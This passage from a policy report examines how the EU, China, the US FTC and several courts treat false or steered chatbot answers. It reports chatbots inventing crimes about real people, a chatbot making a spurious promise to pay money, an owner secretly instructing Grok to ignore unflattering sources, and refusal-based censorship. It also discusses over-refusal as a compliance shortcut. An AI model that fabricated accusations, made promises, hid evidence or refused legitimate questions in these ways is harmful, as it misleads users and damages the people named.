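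That same month, noyb complained to the Norwegian authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had told him he was serving 21 years in prison for killing two of his sons and trying to kill a third. It had mixed the invented crime with correct details about his children and home town. By then, ChatGPT could search the web for information about him and no longer repeated the story, so the visible improvement came from a product change rather than a ruling. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

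A task force of the EU's data protection authorities concluded in May 2024 that warning users about ChatGPT's unreliability was useful but not enough to satisfy the GDPR's accuracy principle. A company that settles a consumer case in Italy by adding a warning banner may therefore still be in breach of data protection law.

The easiest way to comply is to make the chatbot refuse to discuss anyone who complains. This suits a private person like Holmen. Mayors have more reason than most people to complain, and the refusal is a worse outcome for them because voters want to examine a mayor's record.

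### A proposed duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, examined EU law and found only limited truth-telling duties, mostly confined to particular sectors. They want a general duty. They are concerned about "careless speech", by which they mean plausible, confident answers with factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Each answer may do little harm, but they expect that together such answers will degrade science, education and public knowledge over time.

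Wachter and colleagues find existing law inadequate because EU product liability law mostly compensates people for injuries, damaged property and lost data. A student who learns a false version of the French Revolution has suffered none of these. The researchers also considered a proposed AI liability directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn.

"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" argues that developers should have to reduce careless speech and bring their models closer to the truth, through an open and democratic process so that companies do not decide privately what is true. It bases this duty partly on the obligations of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, which exist because people rely on these sources without being able to check everything. It also draws on a German ruling that held Google responsible for its autocomplete suggestions.

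The proposal is broader than Evans and colleagues' ban on negligent falsehoods, since an answer can contain only true statements and still be biased. It is therefore better suited to cases like the chatbot that left declared candidates off its list. But violations are also harder to identify, because people will disagree, often along party lines, about whether a summary of immigration policy is biased.

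The comparison with teachers and libraries is only partly convincing. A history teacher has a known job, but the same chatbot may explain the French Revolution and then draft a novel about it, so a workable accuracy duty would have to depend on what the user asked for. Libraries are also an awkward model because a good library stocks books that contradict one another and doesn't vouch for all of them.

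The forecast of long-term damage is also uncertain, and Wachter and colleagues' legal argument doesn't measure that damage. People may learn more from a chatbot that is right 95% of the time than from whatever they would have read instead. If so, a duty strict enough to make chatbots refuse difficult questions could leave the public worse informed.

Free speech is probably the most serious difficulty. European human rights law protects much false speech, partly because officials who can punish falsehood can also punish dissent. Limiting a system's overall error rate threatens speech less than a power to ban particular statements, but someone must still decide which answers are correct. Wachter and colleagues hope that a democratic process will protect minority views. But a majority can vote for a wrong answer, so the process would need to include appeals and the kind of caveats that Evans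 and colleagues allow.

### China's draft and final rules

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures that would have required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate". No developer could have complied, since every chatbot makes mistakes. The draft would also have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data, and it allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan, then about $14,500.

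The final measures took effect on August 15, 2023 and require much less. Providers must take effective steps, suited to the type of service, to make generated content more accurate and reliable. The guarantee about training data likewise became a duty to take steps to improve that data. The regulator thus replaced a duty to be accurate with a duty to make reasonable efforts, and a Hangzhou court has since applied the same standard to ordinary errors.

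The political requirements stayed strict. Content must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite subversion, damage national unity or spread "false and harmful information". A provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, retrain or otherwise fix the model and report the matter to the authorities. A simple factual error, such as a wrong train time, would not normally trigger these duties.

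Services that could influence public opinion, which in practice include most public chatbots, must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. The developer tests the system and submits the results, along with material such as its test questions and list of blocked keywords. Officials then question the system themselves. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that this could take months and involve repeated rounds of testing. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

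A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, describes the tests. On November 1, 2025, it replaced a similar technical document from 2024 and kept the main pass marks. It is formally a recommended standard, but developers have good reason to follow it because officials use it to assess filings.

| What the assessor checks | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| A random sample of at least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
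| Questions that the system should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| Questions that the system should answer | At most 5% refused |
| A manual sample of at least 4,000 pieces of training data | At least 96% acceptable |

This test is better designed than much of what Western companies publish. A chatbot can fail by refusing too many questions or too few, so a developer can't pass by making it decline everything. Many of the questions it must answer concern China's political system, history and national heroes, so it has to discuss politics acceptably rather than avoid it.

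However, "acceptable" mostly refers to criteria other than factual accuracy. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, breach of copyright and invasion of privacy. It requires at least 2,000 test questions, with 50 on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others. One political risk is "false and harmful information". Another risk, listed for sensitive services such as medical advice, is content that seriously conflicts with scientific common sense or mainstream understanding.

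A developer could therefore write a bank of 2,000 questions with only 70 on these two risks. A chatbot that failed all 70 and passed the rest would score about 96.5%, well above the pass mark. No risk on the list requires a test of ordinary facts such as dates, addresses and deadlines.

Later changes have given factual errors somewhat more attention. In April 2025 the regulator began a campaign against misuse of AI, whose targets included medical and financial services that misled people through hallucinations. By June it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, but for many different reasons, so the total doesn't show whether answers became more accurate. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan, a hundred times the maximum in the 2023 draft, but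 this applies to the most serious failures to deal with prohibited information, not to ordinary mistakes.

### A state that defines truth and checks it

An early example in the Italian case against DeepSeek shows how much political conformity can differ from accuracy. ECC-Net Italy's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on “Hallucinations”* (2025) reports that when asked what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, DeepSeek replied, "Let's talk about something else." The AGCM saw this as possible automated censorship. But the reply contains no false statement, and a banner telling users to check for inaccuracies doesn't address the refusal to answer. The decision that closed the case doesn't mention the example.

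For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused to answer more often, gave shorter answers and made more errors. Pan and Xu compared developers rather than the same models before and after the rules, so the filing system may not be the whole cause. Chinese models also learn from a Chinese internet that had already been censored for years.

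Average truthfulness would barely reflect any of this. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers are false on every subject, and 2% of its answers are about politics. A regulator then makes the developer replace half of the true political answers with false official ones, but also pushes it to cut the error rate on all other subjects to 15%. The overall share of false answers falls from 20% to 15.9%, although 60% of the political answers are now false. An enforcer in any country could hide the same thing by reporting only the average, which is a good reason to publish results by subject.

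Letting the state define the right answer is sometimes acceptable. For example, the law sets the date of an American election. If an American assessor kept using an outdated rule, such as Pennsylvania's rule on envelope dates, journalists and outside researchers could publish the mistake.

In China, the body that approves chatbots also censors the internet, so researchers and journalists there can't freely publish evidence that an official answer is false. Better testing would make the problem worse, because the state could enforce its own errors more thoroughly. A developer whose chatbot told the truth about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown would fail the assessment, however good its evidence.

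## US consumer-protection law and the proposed federal accuracy policy

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that overstates its chatbot's accuracy in advertising. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws. The United States has no general law limiting how often a chatbot may be wrong.

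### Holding companies to their own claims

A company breaks the deception rule if it says, omits or does something likely to mislead customers who act reasonably. The point must also be material, meaning it would probably affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that any particular customer believed the claim.

*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) explains two refinements that matter for AI. Sayyed directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021. A company needs a reasonable basis for any claim that customers could check, but the FTC ignores puffery, the vague boasts that nobody takes literally. A company would need evidence to claim "Our chatbot gets 98% of voting questions right", but probably not to use "Meet your thinking partner", a real AI slogan.

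In 2025 the FTC settled with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing found the detector was 53% accurate on general text. Another company, DoNotPay, paid $193,000 after calling its chatbot a robot lawyer without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

A Texas case dealt directly with hallucinations. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarised patients' conditions, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024 the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and announced a settlement with the company. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. For five years it must either explain what any such figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims.

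To be 95% confident that the rate was below the original figure of one in 100,000, an auditor would have to check roughly 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. If the auditor checked only 10,000 and found none, they could be equally confident only that the rate was below about one in 3,300. A company can also lower its reported rate by defining "severe" narrowly, so the duty to publish the definition is useful.

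Enforcement of this kind could support self-regulation. If an AI company falsely claimed that under 1% of its chatbot's answers about voting were wrong, or that a certifier tested the chatbot every month, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. The FTC can also act against certifiers. In 2014 TRUSTe, the privacy seal company, agreed to pay $200,000 after the FTC alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised.

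But a company can avoid this risk by promising nothing, so companies that publish exact error rates take on a legal risk that vaguer competitors don't. Workado could comply by deleting "98%" from its website without making its detector any more accurate. If a chatbot gives the wrong election date above a notice that it can make mistakes, the company behind it hasn't obviously broken a promise. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It has to obtain an order first, and the company faces penalties only if it breaks that order.

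### The FTC's July 2026 proposal

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply the deception rule to what companies train their models to do. It originated in Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025 to promote a national AI policy and discourage state regulation. The order required the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC approved a draft 2–0 and released it on July 1, 2026.

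The FTC's draft policy starts from what companies tell their customers. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes the advertising the FTC cites, including xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". The FTC infers from such claims, and from the products' purpose, a promise that AI systems aim for the best possible output within their technical and financial limits. It adds that users rely on this promise, citing a *Forbes* column that said over 90% of them do no further fact-checking.

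The FTC considers a company's promise of accuracy false if the company secretly trains its model to aim for something else, whatever its motive. Its main example is a developer who trains a model to change factual answers to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) lists other examples, such as giving in to political pressure or altering outputs to avoid liability under a state law. Rozen and Godoy reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (2026) that even training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses might break the law.

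The draft treats common situations roughly as follows:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Releases a chatbot that makes mistakes because of technical limits | Generally outside the policy |
| Balances accuracy against other aims that users would expect | Usually acceptable |
| Refuses to produce content that the Constitution doesn't protect, or limits outputs for cybersecurity | Exempt |
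| Secretly trains a model to distort factual answers for an ideological aim | Probably deceptive |
| Does the same to comply with a state law | Probably deceptive |
| Gives users a clear and prominent notice of the unexpected aim | May avoid deception |

The exemption for ordinary mistakes makes the policy much narrower than its title suggests. The policy would not cover Muse Spark's wrong election date or most of the errors in the election audits unless somebody introduced them deliberately. If 20% of a chatbot's statements were false and deliberate steering caused 1% of those falsehoods, ending all the steering would lower the rate only to 19.8%. Steering could cause a larger share, but Sayyed points out that the FTC's main evidence of secret distortion is a single news story about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

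A company that wants to keep an aim users don't expect has to tell them about it. A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough, and the notice must be more prominent and persistent the further the system departs from what users expect. Like the Italian settlements over warnings, this approach doesn't require the company to correct any answers.

The draft names Colorado's AI law as one that might force companies to deceive people. The FTC is concerned that a company whose system produces different results for racial or other groups could distort accurate results to avoid liability. It argues that a state cannot require a company to break federal law, so Section 5 overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Colorado had already replaced its original law with a lighter one focused on disclosure, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026)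 describes. The FTC replied that the new version raised many of the same concerns.

The public could comment until July 31, and the Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal on August 31. Even a final version would not create new legal duties. *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026), an analysis by the law firm BCLP, calls a policy statement the agency's least binding tool.

### What users expect a chatbot to do

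The FTC argues convincingly that a company can deceive users by hiding its AI's aims. If a bank secretly paid a developer to make its chatbot favour the bank's mortgages, every statement the chatbot made about them might be true. It could therefore pass a truthfulness test while misleading users who thought it was looking for the best deal. Users would have trouble discovering the arrangement because they can't inspect the training. Sayyed, who criticises most of the draft, agrees that this is deceptive if the difference between the advertised and actual aims is material.

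The draft is weaker on what users believe. Sayyed notes that people who don't check a system's answers clearly rely on them, but may still expect the system to balance accuracy against safety, the law and tone. The FTC accepts that AI systems often have several aims and that users often expect this. Under its existing rules, when an advertisement doesn't make an implied claim reasonably clear, the agency needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that customers understood the advertisement that way.

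The slogans also differ from company to company. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a joint submission from the digital-rights and consumer groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF, argues that "truth-seeking" and "safe, accurate, and secure" are different promises, and that customers may choose between products because of them. The FTC could investigate this cheaply by showing people each company's advertising and asking what they think the chatbot would do if accuracy conflicted with another goal.

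### Would the FTC become a judge of truth?

The First Amendment protects a lot of false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected a general government power to punish falsehood. Fraud and misleading advertising are exceptions, which is why the Workado case raised little constitutional difficulty. But in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expression, and said the government may not correct what it sees as bias in private speech.

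Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF argue that training a model involves similar editorial choices. They compare the draft to a rule requiring newspapers with an undisclosed ideological aim to change their editing or print a warning that satisfies the government. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties organisation, agrees that the Constitution can protect choices about a model's speech, but argues that it does not protect the use of a model to reject job applicants or tenants. It regards discrimination in those decisions as conduct that states may regulate.

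The law is less settled than the newspaper comparison suggests. Sayyed notes that *Moody* left open whether the same protection covers AI training and outputs. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

Under the draft, companies could keep their chosen answers by disclosing their aims, so it doesn't support the strongest version of the objection, that they would have to give whatever answer the FTC considers true. In some cases the FTC could also prove steering without deciding whether an answer was true, for example by citing an internal instruction to hide unfavourable sources. But without such a document, someone at the FTC would have to decide what the accurate answer was before concluding that a company had suppressed it.

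A request for advice about a marriage may have no accurate answer. Sayyed would limit the policy to things an investigator can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated instruction or consulted the sources it named. That would remove much of the threat to speech and exclude most of the political disputes that motivated the draft from its scope.

The objection about political viewpoint is harder to answer. The FTC's examples include "equity" and "left-wing ideology", but the agency exempts some safety restrictions without explaining why users would expect them. Sayyed observes that an undisclosed safety refusal also steers users away from what they asked for. He would apply one rule to all hidden aims and require evidence of what users expected in each case. A neutral rule would still involve the government in speech, but it would be much easier to defend as consumer protection.

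Disclosure requirements also have constitutional limits. The government can usually require companies to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their products, but it has much less power to make a company describe its own values as a departure from accuracy. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF think the government could probably require companies to publish basic technical information and their system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers. They cite a study in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts.

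They are more doubtful about compulsory benchmark results, because many current benchmarks don't reliably measure what they are supposed to. This could affect a compulsory accuracy label like the one for household appliances. An error rate checked against official election dates looks factual enough to survive a legal challenge, but a score for ideological bias probably isn't.

### The claim to override Colorado's law

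Sayyed, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF agree that the FTC can't override a state law with a nonbinding policy statement. The three groups cite a 2010 case in which an appeals court threw out a Federal Communications Commission order against the internet provider Comcast. The commission had tried to enforce principles from one of its own policy statements. Sayyed thinks the FTC could pursue a binding national duty through its formal rulemaking procedure, but the groups think even a formal rule would exceed the powers Congress gave the agency.

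The FTC's own proposal also largely removes the conflict with Colorado. If a state law led a company to alter its outputs, the company could lawfully make the change and tell users about it. Both Sayyed and the groups accept the FTC's stronger point, that complying with a state law doesn't excuse a false claim.

The new Colorado law also doesn't cover most of what the FTC describes. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 and applies to AI that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and medical care. Developers have to supply documentation, and the companies using the systems have to notify the people affected. The law normally wouldn't apply to a general chatbot's answer about the Civil War, so developers have no reason under it to rewrite that answer.

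The FTC also assumes that reducing discrimination makes a system less accurate, when it sometimes makes the system more accurate. The ACLU gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men more often than women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting for that would have made the recommendations more accurate. In other systems, forcing equal results could reduce accuracy, but the FTC would need evidence from the system in question to show that it does.

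In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) objects on similar grounds on behalf of low-income consumers, and it wants the FTC to abandon the draft.

### Pressure without a court case

The FTC concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to define exactly what counts as bias. A company therefore can't know in advance which training choices might lead to an investigation. Suppose responding to an investigation would cost $5 million, and a company thinks its chatbot's answers on a political subject create a 10% risk of one. Spending up to $500,000 to avoid that risk would be worthwhile, and changing the answers would probably cost much less. The company might change them even if it expected to win in court.

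Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF call this jawboning, which means using official statements to pressure private companies. They get the timing wrong in one example. They suggest that the FTC's 2025 request for complaints about social media censorship helped persuade Meta to loosen its moderation rules, but Meta announced those changes on January 7, about six weeks before the request.

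A better example is the agency's demand for documents from Media Matters, a left-leaning group that had criticised Musk's social network X. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked the demand as probable retaliation for the group's speech. Courts can therefore stop some pressure from the agency, but only if a company is willing to challenge its regulator in court.

The subpoenas the FTC sent to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 are weaker evidence. CBS News reported that the subpoenas sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, but it didn't describe an investigation of accuracy claims.

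### Political capture

The draft shows how political interests can influence an accuracy standard before anyone has enforced it. President Trump ordered the FTC to write the draft after removing the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. The FTC (2026) quoted its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that public comments would help the agency produce a policy that advanced Trump's AI goals. The ACLU reminded Ferguson that in September 2025 he had promised to "leave the legislating to the people's representatives in Congress and in the States".

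Ferguson had also opposed an expansive use of Section 5 in an earlier AI case. He dissented from a 2024 settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews, and warned against stretching the agency's authority and discouraging innovation (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). The two positions can be reconciled, because the Rytr case concerned possible misuse by customers, while the 2026 draft concerns a developer's own conduct. But the draft, like the Rytr case in Ferguson's view, depends on courts accepting a new theory with little evidence behind it.

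Elected officials are supposed to set an agency's priorities, so political direction alone doesn't prove capture. Political direction becomes a problem when the officials have an interest in what chatbots answer. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF point out that the Trump White House has described the 2020 election as "rigged and stolen", although Joe Biden won it. A later administration could use the same powers to investigate how chatbots discuss climate change or vaccines. A developer might then have to adjust its chatbot's answers after each election, even though the facts had not changed.

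The government can also influence AI developers as a customer. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be "truth-seeking", which includes answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty, and they must be ideologically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that a model shouldn't favour. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put the conditions into their contracts.

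The first condition would be a good start for a truthfulness standard if it had an error limit and a test. Without them, an official could excuse a model that got thousands of dates wrong and object to one that used the wrong language about race. The order lets vendors meet the neutrality condition partly by disclosing their system prompts, which is easier to check. The order applies only to federal purchases, and even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF accept that the government may have wide freedom to choose what it buys. But a developer that sells the same model to everyone might change the public version to keep a federal contract.

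Some state officials have gone further and treated an unwelcome opinion as deception. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after a test in which chatbots were asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism. He complained that some had put Trump last and suggested that the companies might have broken the state's consumer law. Microsoft's chatbot had reportedly refused to rank them. Such a ranking is an opinion, so it would be a poor basis for a case under the FTC's deception test. The companies still had to deal with a demand for documents about how they trained their models.

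Some countries give officials more direct powers. Under a 2019 law in Singapore, any minister can order someone to publish a correction to a false statement if the minister considers it in the public interest. The recipient can appeal to the courts but normally has to comply in the meantime. Officials with this power could get a wrong election date corrected within hours, much faster than an American investigation could. Several of the first orders went to opposition politicians and other critics who were disputing facts about the government itself.

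India tried to create a government fact-checking unit that could label online claims about the national government as false. Platforms that left those claims up risked losing their legal protection for users' posts. The Bombay High Court struck the rule down in 2024, partly because the government would have judged claims about itself. China's content rules go further, because the authorities can block a chatbot before release.

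American courts make it unlikely that the government could openly impose an official version of the truth, but they offer less protection when a company quietly changes its AI's answers to avoid trouble. A new government would be less able to cause such changes if the regulator could act only on questions whose answers are on the public record, such as election dates.

### When the owner decides

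A chatbot's owner can steer its answers without any government pressure. In February 2025, users found that xAI had instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee for making the change without approval, and the company reversed it. That May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change and started publishing Grok's system prompts.

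In June 2025 Musk also publicly called one of Grok's answers "objectively false" and said he was working on it. The answer was that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. *The New York Times* later put 41 political questions to different versions of Grok and found that, by July, updates had moved more than half of its answers to the right and some to the left. Many of the questions had no correct answer, so the test measured political change rather than accuracy.

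The February instruction would have been a strong case under the FTC's proposed policy. xAI advertised Grok as truth-seeking, and the instruction hid relevant evidence about xAI's owner without telling users. An investigator could have proved this from the prompt alone, without deciding whether Musk had spread misinformation. Including the case as an example would also have helped the FTC show that its policy applied regardless of a company's politics.

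Published system prompts make this kind of steering easier to catch, but an owner can also change a model's behaviour through training, which leaves no instructions to read. Outsiders would then have to compare answers from successive versions, as *The New York Times* did, and look for changes on subjects where the owner has an interest.

An owner usually reaches fewer people than a government. If steering raised the falsehood rate by 10 percentage points for a chatbot with 5% of all use, the overall rate would rise by 0.5 points. If an official rule caused the same increase in systems with 90% of use, the overall rate would rise by 9 points. Users can also leave a steered chatbot, provided they find out, whereas a national rule would affect most of the alternatives too. But the First Amendment restrains only the government, so users have no constitutional claim against a company over its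 owner's changes. The owner can generally make those changes without anyone's approval, unless the company has made a promise that a regulator can enforce.

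## Court claims over false AI statements

People harmed by an AI system's false statement can sue without waiting for a regulator. In Shavell's theory, the prospect of such claims makes companies take care if enough victims sue and win. Most claims so far have been for defamation, which covers false statements that damage the reputation of an identifiable person or business.

### Two claims that failed

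In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. According to the summary, the complaint accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of defrauding a gun-rights group and embezzling its money. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains that Walters had no part in the lawsuit and nobody had accused him of this. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

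Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, lists three independent reasons for the ruling. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as fact, and Riehl didn't believe it. Second, Walters failed to prove that OpenAI was at fault. Third, he failed to prove any harm. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that he admitted under questioning that the summary had not damaged him. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a claimant can recover punitive damages.

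A Chinese claim failed for similar reasons. In 2025 a student asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he corrected it, the chatbot repeated the error, promised to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,700) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there, and the court dismissed his claim in January 2026. Liang notes in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* that neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

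According to Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, the court reasoned that a chatbot isn't a legal person, so its unprompted promise did not bind the company. The court also treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the student had to prove fault. The company had warned users about the chatbot's limits and taken measures against hallucination, and the student had suffered no actual harm. The court also worried that strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution, could hinder innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*.

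### German orders against Google

In January 2026, a Google search for the Munich publisher Verlagshaus24 and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary of search results. The overview began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of luring customers into subscription traps and changing its name to avoid identification. Google's AI had apparently mixed the publisher up with other companies. The article the overview cited didn't mention the publisher.

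The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google on February 2, but a similar overview appeared on February 10. They applied for an injunction. On May 28, Munich Regional Court I (2026) banned eight of the ten statements the publisher had listed, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

The publisher did not have to show that it had lost any sales. Google had the burden of proving several of the damaging claims true, and complaints from unknown users on review sites were not enough. The court refused to ban a claim that the publisher worked with a certain debt collector, because it considered that claim less damaging and the publisher hadn't shown that it was false.

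The ruling may not last. Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW that Google said it would appeal. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes an emerging debate in which a Berlin court issued its own decision days after the ruling.

A court in Aachen also ruled against Google that autumn. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how a colleague alerted a doctor to an answer from AI Mode, a part of Google Search that writes its own answers. The answer attributed to the doctor a suspension from work, a criminal conviction and several employment cases, all of which concerned another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter didn't help either, so he went to court and won a temporary injunction.

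### An airline held to its chatbot's answer

A false answer can also cost a customer money without harming anyone's reputation. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay.

In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt just over C$800, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, calling it "a remarkable submission", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

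The Hangzhou chatbot also promised money, but the two cases clearly differ. Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about its fares, and Moffatt bought a ticket because of the chatbot's answer. The student had little reason to think a chatbot could offer him 100,000 yuan on the company's behalf, and he lost nothing by believing it.

### American suits against Google and Meta

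Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has much better evidence of harm than Walters had. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts. Former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued it, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The company alleges in its complaint that none of the sources Google cited contained the accusation.

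Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. Google moved the case to federal court, and that July Wolf River asked to have it sent back to state court. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether Google is liable.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely stated that he took part in the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol. They settled in August, and he became an adviser to Meta on AI bias. In October he sued Google for $15 million over 22 statements, including accusations of rape and an invented criminal record.

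In July 2026 a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). At this stage the judge had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations and ask only whether he could conceivably win, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google defamed him.

The judge accepted some very weak evidence under this low standard. To show that other people had seen the falsehoods, Starbuck relied partly on a response from Google's AI, which put the number of users it had given false information about him at 2,843,917. Google objected that he was trusting a system he accused of constantly making things up. The judge accepted the number for now because it could be true. It could easily be another hallucination, and Starbuck will need better evidence at trial. He also says that two people asked him about the accusations, but he hasn't named them.

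### Where the courts differ

| Case | Is it the company's own statement? | Fault required | Effect of a disclaimer | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Decided on other grounds | At least negligence, which he didn't prove | Helped OpenAI | None, as he admitted |
| Hangzhou student | The promise did not bind the company | Negligence, which he didn't prove | Helped the company | Required, but not shown |
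| Munich publisher | Yes | None for an injunction | General distrust of AI was no defence | Damage to reputation, without proof of loss |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Yes | Negligence, which he proved | Not the deciding issue | The discount he missed |
| Starbuck v. Google | Not decided; Google assumed only that AI output can be defamatory | Knowledge or recklessness | Left for later | Emotional distress is enough for now |

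Some of the disagreement arises because the claimants wanted different things. An order to stop repeating a statement places little burden on Google, so German courts can grant one without proof of fault or financial loss. Walters and the student, by contrast, were claiming money.

The Munich court gave the fullest reasons for treating the output as the company's own. Google's AI had written new sentences instead of listing links, and some of the accusations appeared on none of the linked pages. If Google weren't responsible, the publisher would have had nobody to sue, because the linked websites had never accused the publisher. The law firm SKW Schwarz explains that a company in this position loses most of the legal protection that search engines have for other people's content.

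The courts differ more sharply on disclaimers. The Georgia court reasoned that they made it less reasonable for Riehl to believe the summary, and it counted them as evidence of OpenAI's care. In Munich, Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that being able to disprove a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it, and that an overview would be of little use if people had to check every link. It also noted that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so a prominent warning might have helped Google somewhat.

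The Delaware judge wouldn't consider Google's warnings until there was evidence of what they said and who saw them. This is sensible, since a banner above every answer is very different from a sentence in the terms of service. But if any visible banner were enough to win a case, companies could cheaply add one instead of making their systems more accurate, and the experiments on warnings suggest that users would gain little from the banner.

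### Negligence and negligent falsehoods

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew that the system hallucinated. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the court's answer that finding OpenAI negligent on that basis would amount to strict liability. Walters needed to show what a reasonable company would have done differently, but he had no evidence. The court found that testimony from OpenAI's expert showed that the company led the industry in trying to reduce such errors.

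Evans and colleagues' test for a negligent falsehood compares the statement with what AI systems of the time could do, whereas the Georgia court asked whether the company had been careless. A careful company could therefore win in court even if almost every rival chatbot would have answered correctly.

The comparison with other systems could still have helped Walters. If he had given Riehl's request to several other chatbots and most had summarised the complaint correctly or declined, he could have argued that OpenAI had a practical way to prevent the error. Leading the industry would also count for less if every company's chatbot made the same mistake, as all six in the ISD test did with the Pennsylvania rule.

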